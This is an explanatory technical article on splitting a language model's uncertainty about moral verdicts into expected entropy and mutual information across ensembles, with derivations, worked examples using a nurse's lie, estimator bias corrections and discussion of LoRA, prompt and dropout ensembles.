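# Splitting a language model's uncertainty about moral verdicts with ensembles: expected entropy and mutual information

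## What does it mean to split a language model's uncertainty about a moral verdict?

A language model can answer a moral question with probabilities, for example 60% for "permissible" and 40% for "wrong". These probabilities, called the model's verdict distribution for that question, show that the answer is uncertain but not where the uncertainty comes from. Since the early 1990s, machine learning researchers have worked on a way to divide such uncertainty into two parts by using several predictors. They put the same question to every predictor, average the probabilities and measure the uncertainty of the average. Part of that uncertainty is already present in the individual predictors' answers, and the rest comes from differences between those answers. By convention, the first part is attributed to the question itself, and the second is treated as uncertainty that more training data or a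 better model would remove.

A dying man asks his nurse whether his estranged son has called. The son hasn't, but the nurse says he has. Suppose ten versions of a language model judge whether the lie was permissible or wrong, and their probabilities average 50% for each verdict. Every version might have given 50/50, or five might have put all their probability on "permissible" and the other five all of theirs on "wrong".

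Machine-learning papers call such a group of predictors an ensemble and each predictor a member. The two ensembles have the same average, so no calculation based only on the average can distinguish them. The difference matters to a user who runs only one member. Any member of the first ensemble gives an even split, while a member of the second gives one verdict with complete certainty, and another member can give the opposite verdict with the same certainty.

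The split distinguishes the two cases using entropy, which rises as probability spreads over more answers. Entropy is zero bits when one answer has all the probability, one bit for an even split between two answers and two bits for an even split among four. The total entropy is the entropy of the averaged verdict distribution, which is one bit in both ensembles. The expected entropy is the average of the members' own entropies, which is one bit in the first ensemble and zero in the second. The mutual information across members is the total entropy minus the expected entropy, so it is zero in the first ensemble and one bit in the second. Most real ensembles fall between these extremes.

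### How a model yields a verdict distribution

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a multiple-choice prompt lists "A: permissible" and "B: wrong" and stops where the letter should come, the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token give a verdict. Suppose "A" has 0.36, "B" has 0.24, and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.40. Dropping the rest and rescaling gives 60% for "permissible" and 40% for "wrong". Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, read answers this way from a small model that takes questions about music recordings. The method needs only one pass through the model, and the result doesn't depend on the sampling temperature, the setting that makes generated text more or less random.

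The alternative is to sample the model's answer many times and count how often each verdict appears. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that used an answer's frequency across samples as the model's confidence in it. Counting suits models that reason at length before they reach a verdict, and it still works when a developer keeps the token probabilities private. Counting free-text answers requires grouping them by meaning first, since "that was fine" and "she did nothing wrong" are the same verdict in different words. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a technique that does this with a second model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another.

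The two methods can give different results for the same model. Maheshwari and Raina found that the model answered 55.7% of their benchmark questions correctly when they used first-token probabilities, while its published score, based on written-out answers, was 58.6%. They attribute the gap to the change of method and their shorter audio clips.

If ten runs of one model give five "permissible" and five "wrong" verdicts, they are evidence of a single member with an even split, because all ten draw on the same verdict distribution. The tally can be mistaken for the second ensemble above, whose members are confident and contradict each other. Counting the runs as ten members treats uncertainty within one member as disagreement between members, which makes the mutual information misleadingly high.

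### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the posterior

The two parts are conventionally called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them with two questions. The first is whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails. Even the best possible model of the coin can only give a probability for each side. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however good the model is, given the information in the question. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds, but a dictionary shows that it means head. This is epistemic uncertainty, which a better model or more training data would remove.

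Hou and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. A model that is unsure about "What is 2+3?" lacks knowledge that it could have acquired. No amount of knowledge would settle "Who is the president of this country?", because the question leaves out the country and the date. The person asking could add them, so the uncertainty is "irreducible" only for this wording of the question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same thing with ordinary data, where two classes that overlap when a learner sees one feature of each object can separate completely once it sees a second. The nurse's case also leaves out a fact that might matter to the verdict, namely whether the man had asked his carers always to tell him the truth.

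On this account, a single network gives no indication of its epistemic uncertainty, because it outputs probabilities without showing how far to trust them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which one forecaster is very certain that the chance of rain is 50% and another offers 20% as a best guess from little data. The second forecaster has more epistemic uncertainty, even though 20% is further from an even chance.

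Bayesian statistics expresses that sort of ignorance as a posterior, a probability distribution over models, or over their parameters, given the data. For example, before a bent coin is first tossed, many values for its chance of heads are plausible. Each toss makes some values more probable and others less, and the posterior is the resulting distribution over them. It is still wide after ten tosses but narrow after ten thousand, although the next toss is about as hard to predict as the first one was. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the posterior narrows, and the uncertainty that remains about the next toss is aleatoric.

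For a neural network, the posterior is a distribution over the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large network has too many parameters to compute the posterior exactly. The usual substitute, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe, is a finite ensemble whose members represent some of the parameter settings that the data leave plausible. Mutual information across the members then estimates how much the uncertainty about the answer would fall if one learned which setting was right.

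### What can serve as a member

Researchers can compute this split for any collection of verdict distributions, and they have produced such collections in different ways. A *deep ensemble* consists of copies of one architecture that differ in random seed, data order or data sample. Most groups lack the resources to train a large language model from scratch several times, so the copies usually share one pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) computes total entropy and mutual information for such ensembles, and its formulas treat the members as samples from the posterior.

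A *prompt ensemble* needs no training, since one fixed model answers several versions of the prompt. Maheshwari and Raina shuffled the order of the four answer options, which cannot affect which option is correct, and treated each ordering as a member of the ensemble. Averaging over four orderings raised accuracy from 55.7% to 59.2%. Mutual information was a worse guide to which answers were wrong than the entropy of a single run, because the members often disagreed on questions where their average gave the correct answer.

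A *multi-model ensemble* puts the same question to models from different developers or families. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) comes close to this by pairing Qwen 2.5 models with Qwen 3 models of similar size. The two generations differ in their training but are more closely related than models from different companies.

### Where the split comes from

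The decomposition began as a way to decide which measurement to take next. Labels cost money, so a learner that can choose its own examples should choose informative ones. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, derived Bayesian measures of how informative a candidate measurement is expected to be. He added a warning that still applies: the measures assume that the hypothesis space, the set of models under consideration, is correct, which may be their main weakness.

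Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave an easier way to compute how much a new label is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior over a model's parameters. Computing this directly means estimating entropies over a huge parameter space and updating the posterior for every candidate example and every label it might receive. Houlsby and colleagues pointed out that the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the parameters and the unknown label. It can therefore be computed from the predicted labels, as total entropy minus expected entropy, which for a yes/no question requires only the entropies of yes/no predictions. The best example to label next is one where the averaged prediction is very uncertain because individual parameter settings confidently disagree, so the method is called Bayesian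 Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

They also explained why total entropy alone is a poor guide to which labels to request. A learner that follows it can keep requesting labels where they are noisy, because the entropy there stays high. Subtracting expected entropy removes the contribution of this noise. BALD therefore favors cases like the second ensemble's in the nurse example over cases like the first's.

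BALD still needed a posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a method that did not. They trained several networks, five by default, on the same data with different random starting weights and the data in different orders, then averaged the predictions. Training each network on its own resampled version of the data, as is standard with other kinds of ensemble, made the results worse. They presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian methods and did not claim that the networks were draws from a posterior. Even so, as Jain and Bates (2025) observe in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, practitioners often rely on deep ensembles to estimate mutual information, a Bayesian quantity that requires a posterior, because the posterior is hard to approximate.

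In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) applied the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", already in use elsewhere, to the two terms. They called expected entropy the aleatoric part and the rest of the total entropy the epistemic part, and showed that MacKay's framework for choosing data leads to the same epistemic term. One of their tests used 750 points along a curve with varying noise, with dense clusters of data and sparse stretches between them. The epistemic term was high where data were scarce, as it should be, but total entropy did not identify those regions.

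The scheme became harder to apply with language models, and its labels became less stable. Hou and colleagues judged both Bayesian networks and deep ensembles impractical or far too computationally demanding for models of this size, so they kept the model fixed and varied the input. Their method generates several clarifications of an ambiguous question (for example, that "this country" means the United States), runs the model on each clarified version, and splits the entropy of the averaged answer. The equation is almost identical to the one for deep ensembles, but the labels are swapped. Disagreement across clarifications measures aleatoric uncertainty, since it comes from the ambiguity of the question, and the remaining average entropy roughly estimates epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues concede that this use of "epistemic" departs from the traditional definition.

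### Two questions about the split

That exchange of names is the clearest sign that the algebra doesn't determine what its terms mean. Their meaning depends largely on what the ensemble's members are samples of. Suppose ten members, each certain of its verdict, split five against five on the nurse's lie, so that the mutual information is one bit. If the members are ten wordings of one prompt, the split shows that the verdict depends on phrasing. If they are ten fine-tuned copies of one model, it shows that the fine-tuning data didn't settle the matter, or that chance in training decided it. If they are models from ten developers, it may reflect different decisions about data and about how an assistant ought to talk about lying. Agreement needs the same care, because ignorance that all members share never appears as disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out this gap in BALD, which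 they describe as the most common measure of disagreement in ensembles.

The other question is what the terms mean when the answer is a moral verdict. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that even in ordinary classification, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and the same variability can count as either depending on the choice of models and features. Ordinary classification at least has labels to check against. A dictionary would resolve epistemic uncertainty about "kichwa", but it's unclear what would resolve it for the nurse's lie, about which thoughtful people who know all the facts may still disagree.

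## How are the two terms computed?

The calculation needs only the members' verdict distributions and a weight for each member, usually an equal one. It starts from the surprise of an answer. An answer with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a certain answer has none and an answer with probability one half has one bit. Entropy is the average surprise. For a distribution p that gives probability p(k) to verdict k,

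H(p) = Σₖ p(k) log₂(1/p(k)),

and a verdict with probability zero adds nothing to the sum.

### Why the two terms add up to the total

Suppose an ensemble has M members. Member m has verdict distribution pₘ and weight wₘ, and the weights sum to one. The weighted average of the members' distributions is q = Σₘ wₘ pₘ. Total entropy is H(q), and expected entropy is Σₘ wₘ H(pₘ).

The difference between them is an average distance from the members to q. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

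D(pₘ‖q) = Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂(pₘ(k)/q(k)).

This is the extra surprise, on average, for someone who expects verdicts to follow q when they really come from member m. It is zero if pₘ and q are the same and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives

D(pₘ‖q) = Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂(1/q(k)) − H(pₘ).

Now average both sides over the members. In the sum on the right, only pₘ(k) changes from one member to the next, and its weighted average is q(k) by definition. The sum therefore becomes Σₖ q(k) log₂(1/q(k)), which is H(q). Rearranging,

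H(q) = Σₘ wₘ H(pₘ) + Σₘ wₘ D(pₘ‖q).

The last term is the mutual information across members, also called the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) uses it under that name to measure disagreement between separately trained networks. If we pick a member at random and sample one verdict from its distribution, the mutual information is the average number of bits the verdict reveals about which member gave it. It is zero if all members have the same distribution.

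Mutual information can't be negative, because entropy is concave. With two verdicts, the graph of entropy against the probability of "permissible" is an arch that rises from zero to one bit at 0.5 and falls back to zero. A straight line between any two points on the arch runs below it. For example, two members that give "permissible" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 each have an entropy of 0.722 bits, but their average probability, 0.5, has an entropy of one bit.

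Mutual information also has an upper limit. If the weights are equal, q contains each member's distribution with weight 1/M, so q(k) is at least pₘ(k)/M. The ratio inside the logarithm is then at most M, so no member's divergence from q can exceed log₂ M, and neither can the average divergence, which is the mutual information. The number of verdicts imposes a similar limit, since mutual information is never more than total entropy. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) combines the two limits into one, the logarithm of the number of members or the number of verdicts, whichever is smaller. A question with two verdicts therefore yields at most one bit, however many members the ensemble has. The same theory covers unequal weights, which *DISCO* (2025) handles by entering a model several times, in proportion to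 its weight.

The derivation doesn't use training data or a posterior, so it holds for any weighted set of distributions. If m indexed scenarios shown to one model, for example, the derivation would give the mutual information across scenarios, which is a different quantity from the mutual information across ensemble members.

The epistemic reading relies on a posterior. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, derive the same equation from a posterior over a network's weights, assuming that the training data carry no further information about the answer given the weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) adds the condition that both the prior (the distribution over parameters before any data) and the model of how parameters produce answers must be well specified. Jain and Bates show why, under a posterior, we should expect mutual information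 to shrink as training data accumulate. That reasoning does not apply when the ensemble members are four prompts. Even with a true posterior, it is disputed whether the terms would measure noise and ignorance.

### A worked example

Suppose four equally weighted members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 to the verdict that the nurse's lie is "permissible". The average probability is 0.55, and the entropy of a 55/45 split is 0.993 bits. The members' own entropies are 0.469, 0.722, 0.881 and 0.722 bits, and their average, the expected entropy, is 0.699 bits. Subtracting this from 0.993 gives 0.294 bits of mutual information.

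We can check this result using the identity. The members' divergences from the average are 0.422, 0.198, 0.184 and 0.372 bits, and their mean is again 0.294 bits. The table compares this ensemble with the two extremes.

| Probabilities of "permissible" | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.699 | 0.294 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
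| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both the first and last ensembles, two members favor each verdict, but the mutual information differs by a factor of more than three because the first ensemble's members are much less sure. A simpler measure, the share of pairs of members that favor different verdicts, is two thirds for both. It also misses disagreement that doesn't change the favored verdict. If two members give "permissible" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, the simpler measure is zero, but their mutual information is 0.172 bits. The better measure depends on the use, and the simpler one may be enough for someone who acts only on the favored verdict.

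### Obtaining each member's verdict distribution

Someone with access to a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, can get the probabilities of the answer letters directly. If the list of verdicts is short, they can then compute the entropies exactly by summing over it. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives a general estimator that samples answers from the ensemble members, and treats the sum as a special case for categorical answers that requires less computation.

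The option labels should be ones the model is used to. Maheshwari and Raina built one ensemble whose prompts labelled the options A to D, 1 to 4, W to Z or i to iv. Their model kept giving probability to "A" to "D" even when the prompt used other labels, and the ensemble's accuracy was only 42.7%.

Language models also tend to favor particular positions in a list, so it's sensible to ask each question with the options in different orders. Two verdicts have two orders and four have 24. Before averaging, the analyst has to translate the letters back into verdicts, since "A" may mean "permissible" in one prompt and "wrong" in the next. Suppose a model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. If each order is treated as a separate ensemble member, the entropy splits into 0.734 bits of expected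 entropy and 0.147 bits of mutual information. If the average over orders is treated as the verdict distribution of a single member, all 0.881 bits are expected entropy. In an ensemble of several models, averaging over orders first therefore prevents the effect of position from being counted as disagreement between models.

Anyone computing the two terms must also decide how to treat refusals. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to one discards the probability of all other tokens. Maheshwari and Raina defend this for a test where one of four options must be correct, but the defense is weaker for moral questions, because a model may decline to judge. If "A" has probability 0.036, "B" has 0.024 and nearly all the rest goes to the opening words of a refusal, rescaling still gives 60% and 40%, as it would for a model that rarely refuses and favors "A" over "B" in the same ratio.

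One solution is to count refusal as a third answer. This raises the maximum entropy from 1 bit to 1.585 bits, and mutual information can then reflect disagreement about whether to answer as well as about the verdict. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, note that mutual information is an exact sum of contributions from each answer. The contribution of answer k is the average over members of pₘ(k) log₂(pₘ(k)/q(k)). Suppose two members both refuse with probability 0.2, but otherwise one always answers "permissible" and the other "wrong". The mutual information is 0.8 bits, with 0.4 bits from each verdict and none from refusal.

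*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for estimating language models' uncertainty, calls methods that need logits "white-box" and those that need only sampled answers "black-box". When a model reasons before it answers, sampling is necessary even if the logits are visible, because the probability of answering "A" or "B" depends on the chain of reasoning that came before. The model's verdict distribution is the average over chains. If the logits are visible, averaging the letter probabilities at the ends of several chains gives a less noisy estimate than counting the letters.

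Sampling makes the result depend on temperature. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) write in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that choosing another temperature effectively means using a different language model. They ask analysts to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they sample. At a temperature of zero, a model always outputs its most probable token. If the four members with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 answer with a single letter at that setting, their tallies are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the mutual information rises from 0.294 bits to 1 bit. The members' underlying probabilities haven't changed, but the tallies no longer show each member's uncertainty.

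### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

If one member always writes "that was fine" and another always writes "she did nothing wrong", counting exact strings gives one bit of mutual information even though the two members agree. Semantic clustering avoids this by putting two answers in the same cluster if a second model judges that each follows from the other. A member's verdict distribution is the share of its answers in each cluster. All members must share the same clusters, so the analyst should pool their answers before grouping them.

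An answer such as "It was kind, but she shouldn't have lied" is hard to group, because it might belong with "wrong" or with neither verdict. Herbold and Lemmerich describe the existing methods as either hard clustering, which puts each answer in one group, or soft clustering, which lets an answer count partly towards several. The choice of grouping affects the split, because merging two groups can lower mutual information but never raise it.

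Clustering doesn't guarantee a better measure of uncertainty. *LM-Polygraph* scored methods by how well they picked out poor answers for rejection, with one for a perfect ranking and zero for a random one. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, semantic entropy (the entropy over clusters) scored 0.32, while the plain probability of the generated answer scored 0.35. The test used single models and factual questions with fairly short answers, where wording may matter less than in a paragraph of moral advice.

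### Token-level and sequence-level versions

Researchers can also apply the split to text without extracting a verdict. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) shows how to do this for translation and speech recognition, where the output is a sequence of tokens.

At the token level, all members receive the same preceding text, and the split applies to their next-token distributions. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) computes mutual information this way and averages it over the length of the text. Its members come from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass. The average is better suited to measuring general disagreement than disagreement about a verdict. If mutual information is one bit at the word "wrong" in a 60-token answer and zero at the other 59 tokens, the average is only 0.017 bits. Members that reach the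 same verdict in different styles can produce a higher average.

The sequence-level version assigns probabilities to whole answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences, too many to sum over, so Malinin and Gales sample answers instead. To estimate mutual information, they pick a member, sample an answer from it, and take the logarithm of the ratio of that member's probability for the answer to the average probability across members. The mean over many samples estimates the average divergence in the identity above. They also divide by the number of tokens, since longer answers tend to have more entropy.

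This estimate requires separate samples from every member. A less compute-intensive one samples from the ensemble's combined distribution and averages the token-level mutual information across the generated tokens. It needs no computation beyond normal generation with an ensemble, but Malinin and Gales point out that it doesn't converge to the true value, even with unlimited samples.

Ensemble members can be combined by averaging their probabilities over whole answers or at each token. Suppose one member always writes "quite right" and the other always writes "plainly wrong". Averaging over whole answers gives each phrase 50%. Averaging at each token can produce "quite wrong", which neither member would write, if the second member would continue "quite" with "wrong". Only the average over whole answers fits the sequence-level definition of the split.

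### Too few members

An ensemble is often a small sample from a much larger population, such as all the copies that fine-tuning could have produced with different random seeds. If the members are drawn independently, then on average their expected entropy is correct but their mutual information is too low. A small ensemble's mean varies around the population's mean, and because entropy is concave, this variation lowers the entropy of the ensemble's mean on average. Christensen and colleagues show that the shortfall equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ensemble's mean to the population's, and that it disappears as the ensemble grows.

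Suppose half of all possible copies are certain that the nurse's lie was permissible and the other half are certain that it was wrong. The population's mutual information is then one bit. Four random copies divide evenly with probability 3/8, split three to one with probability 1/2, and agree completely with probability 1/8. The mutual information estimates in these cases are 1, 0.811 and 0 bits, so the average estimate is 0.781 bits.

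A simple correction multiplies the mutual information estimate by S/(S−1), where S is the number of members. It rests on an approximation that Toure and Stephens derive for members whose probabilities are close together. The mutual information is roughly half the sum, over all verdicts, of the variance of the members' probabilities divided by their mean. The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.443 bits. A variance measured around the sample's own mean is too small by a factor of (S−1)/S on average, and the correction undoes this. *Favour* (2023) derives the same factor for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, assuming independent members with a common mean and small deviations from it.

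For the four members in the worked example, the correction raises 0.294 bits to 0.392. It is less reliable when the members' probabilities are far apart, and Christensen and colleagues note that no single multiplier works for Kullback–Leibler divergence in general. For the certain copies, it raises the average from 0.781 bits to 1.041. For an even split among four copies, it gives 1.333 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for two verdicts.

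Christensen and colleagues instead use the jackknife, which recalculates total entropy without each member in turn and estimates the bias from the changes. In the worked example, it gives 0.385 bits, close to the result of the simpler correction. Christensen and colleagues warn that the jackknife can fail when there are few members and their predictions are nearly certain. For the certain copies, it averages 1.056 bits, slightly worse than the multiplier.

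Another option is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over pairs of members, which avoids computing the entropy of the mean. Gillis and colleagues note that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of members. Malinin and Gales add that the pairwise measure doesn't divide total entropy cleanly into two parts. It also becomes infinite when one member assigns zero probability to a verdict and another assigns it a nonzero probability.

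These corrections make sense only if the ensemble represents a larger population. If a company uses five models and wants to know how much those five disagree, the uncorrected value is right. Ten prompts written by one researcher are a harder case, because they represent a larger set of possible prompts but are hardly independent draws from it.

Small ensembles also limit which combinations of the two terms can occur. Suppose three members are certain that the lie was wrong and the fourth gives that verdict a probability of 90%. Total entropy is 0.169 bits, of which 0.117 is expected entropy and 0.051 is mutual information. Christensen and colleagues' result implies that no four members with the same total can have more mutual information than this. A very large ensemble with the same total could have more if 2.5% of its members were certain of "permissible" and the rest were certain of "wrong".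 In their tests on image classifiers, the share of mutual information in total entropy rose with the number of members and fell to about 20% for the largest networks. When members are nearly certain and agree, a low share may therefore be due to the ensemble's small size.

### Too few runs per member

Counting sampled answers causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose two members both give 50% to each verdict, and each is run twice. A member is equally likely to repeat its verdict, which gives a tally with zero entropy, or to give one of each, which gives a tally with one bit. Expected entropy therefore averages 0.5 bits instead of one. The four pooled verdicts have an average entropy of 0.781 bits, so the estimated mutual information averages 0.281 bits, even though the members are identical and the true value is zero.

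*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) estimates that the entropy of a tally of n runs over K possible verdicts is too low by about (K−1)/(2n) nats. Mutual information across M members is too high by about (M−1)(K−1)/(2N) nats, where N is the total number of runs across all members. The table shows these approximate errors for four identical members, each split 50/50, whose true mutual information is zero.

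| Runs per member | Average mutual information (bits) | Approximation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.402 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In the worked example, the false disagreement is larger than the real disagreement when each member is run twice. Subtracting the approximation removes nearly all of the error at ten runs but only two thirds of it at two. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of subtraction, alongside estimators that limit the worst possible error. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) estimates the bias by resampling the data. A simple check is to shuffle the sampled verdicts among the members many times, recomputing the mutual information after each shuffle. The average is roughly the disagreement to expect if all members had the same distribution.

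The error also affects how to divide a fixed number of runs among members. With 40 runs, four identical members at 50/50 with ten runs each would show an average of 0.058 bits of false disagreement, while twenty with two runs each would show 0.482. Adding members therefore reduces one bias but increases false disagreement unless the total number of runs also grows. Token probabilities avoid this trade-off when the model answers immediately, because a single pass gives a member's whole verdict distribution.

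## What do fine-tuned copies of one model sample?

Of the possible kinds of member, fine-tuned copies of one model have the strongest claim to give mutual information its epistemic meaning. On the Bayesian reading, the weights of each copy are a draw from the posterior p(θ | D), where θ stands for the weights and D for the training data. The average of the copies' answers then approximates

p(verdict | question, D) = ∫ p(verdict | question, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

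By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. True posterior sampling draws sets of weights in proportion to that product. Ordinary training starts from random or pretrained weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss until someone stops it. The final weights depend on the starting weights, the order of the examples and the stopping time, and there is no general reason why they should occur in proportion to their posterior probability. Calling the copies posterior samples therefore requires an argument that they come close enough.

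### Can random seeds stand in for a posterior?

Wilson and Izmailov gave deep ensembles a Bayesian interpretation in 2020, an argument Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had not made. In Jain and Bates's summary of this line of work, networks trained from different random weights settle in different low-loss regions, and together they can resemble high-quality samples from the posterior. A method that explores only the region around one trained network would miss the others.

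A more formal argument uses variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander use a family in which each distribution is a set of narrow peaks, one per network. The distance to the posterior then reduces to a sum of ordinary training losses, one per network, each with a penalty for moving away from the center of the prior. On this account, training an ensemble in the normal way, with the right penalty, is already approximate Bayesian inference.

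The weak point is that each term in the sum involves only one network, so the sum doesn't reward differences between networks. If there were a single best set of weights and training always found it, all the peaks would be in the same place and the mutual information would be zero. In practice, random starts and data orders make the networks differ. Mutual information measures how much the members differ, and the argument supports the choice of each member without showing that they differ by the right amount.

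Jain and Bates offer a rival reading that doesn't start from a prior. They ask how much a prediction would change if the training data had been a different sample from the same source. They show that, with plenty of data, the Bayesian mutual information has the same approximate form that Toure and Stephens derived for members with similar probabilities. For two answers it is v/(2p(1−p)) nats, where p is now the true probability of one answer and v is the variance of the model's estimate of it across samples of data. If the estimate typically varies by 0.05, the mutual information is about 0.007 bits when the true probability is 0.5 and 0.038 bits when it is 0.95. The same variation produces about five times as much mutual information when the right answer is nearly certain, which makes sense if mutual information is meant to measure avoidable uncertainty.

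They then estimate this quantity with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that simulates new samples by reusing the original one. They give every training example a random weight, retrain the model, and repeat. As the amount of data grows, the mutual information among the retrained models approaches the Bayesian value if the model family includes the true distribution and the data determine a single set of parameters.

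A retrained network depends on both its random seed and its reweighted data, so Jain and Bates divide the bootstrap estimate into two parts. The resampling part is the mutual information across versions of the data, after averaging over seeds within each version. The seed part is the remaining disagreement, which is between seeds that share the same data. A deep ensemble varies only the seed, so it should capture the seed part and miss the resampling part. Jain and Bates tested this on four classification tasks, fitting a line through the test examples to compare typical sizes.

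| Task | Resampling part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

If we treat these slopes as plain ratios, a deep ensemble recovers roughly 54% to 78% of the bootstrap estimate. The figure is about 62% for the news task, which is the closest to our case because Jain and Bates fine-tuned a small pretrained language model for it.

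Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture the larger part of an estimate that is correct in the limit. But the theorem covers cases where the data pick out one best set of parameters, which a perfect optimizer would reach from any seed, so the seed part would be zero. The seed part is large in the experiments because the data don't pick out one best set of parameters for a neural network. The theorem therefore best supports the resampling part, which deep ensembles leave out. Jain and Bates concede that their assumptions about the model and its parameters look tenuous for deep networks. They also suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would, which is odd advice if the uncertainty is epistemic in the sense of coming from a shortage of data.

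### Members from dropout

Dropout takes less compute than fine-tuning several copies, because a single trained network can supply as many ensemble members as there is time to run. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one part. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on afterward and run the same input many times. They interpret each pass as a sample from the Bayesian predictive distribution, and Jain and Bates adopt this interpretation in one experiment. One experiment on moral dilemmas has used dropout at inference with language models.

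All these members come from one training run, so they can't show what another run would have learned. Their disagreement also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. At a rate of zero, every pass is identical, even if the network has seen little data.

Jain and Bates's experiment shows how uncertain the scale of such estimates can be. They trained one small network to read handwritten digits, then used influence functions to approximate how its parameters would change if the training examples were weighted differently, without retraining it. The mutual information across 100 of these approximate networks correlated with the dropout estimate but was about ten times smaller. They suspect that the influence-function estimate is low because it starts from a single trained network, but dropout does too, so that can't be the whole explanation. Balabanov and Linander, citing several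 earlier comparisons, see strong indications that deep ensembles approximate the posterior more accurately than dropout does.

### A LoRA ensemble, step by step

Balabanov and Linander worked out their Bayesian account in 2024 for fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. The model is now old, but their method is still a clear example of what people mean when they call fine-tuned copies posterior samples.

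They treated the pretrained weights as prior knowledge, using a normal prior centered on those weights with the same variance, 1/λ, in every direction. The smaller the variance, the closer the copies stay to the pretrained model. During training, this prior becomes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared size of the change in the weights. They tried four values of λ/2 between 0.01 and 10 and kept the ones that worked best on validation questions.

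LoRA restricts the change to a weight matrix to a product BA of two thin matrices. In this experiment, the product had a rank of at most eight. Balabanov and Linander added such products only to the query and value matrices, which help determine how the model relates one token to another. That left 3.4 million numbers to train, about 0.05% of the model. In each of five copies, A started with random values and B with zeros.

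They trained the copies for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on multiple-choice questions, and scored only the answer token. One ensemble learned from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Two others learned from the science and social science parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Each copy's distribution over answers consisted of the probabilities of the five answer letters and a sixth category for all other tokens, which nearly always had a probability close to zero.

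The CommonsenseQA ensemble did best on validation questions after three epochs. With further training, accuracy barely fell, but the copies became overconfident in their wrong answers. Averaging the five copies' predictions removed much of this overconfidence, so the copies must have grown more confident in different answers. On MMLU, averaging made no significant difference. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, which the copies overfitted before they had learned much that generalized.

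The two terms also changed differently on unfamiliar questions. When the CommonsenseQA ensemble answered MMLU science questions after three epochs, many of its wrong answers had high total entropy and low mutual information, so the copies were unsure in the same way. Mutual information rose in later epochs, more for wrong answers than for right ones. On social science questions, total entropy fell with further training, and the copies became confident but were still wrong.

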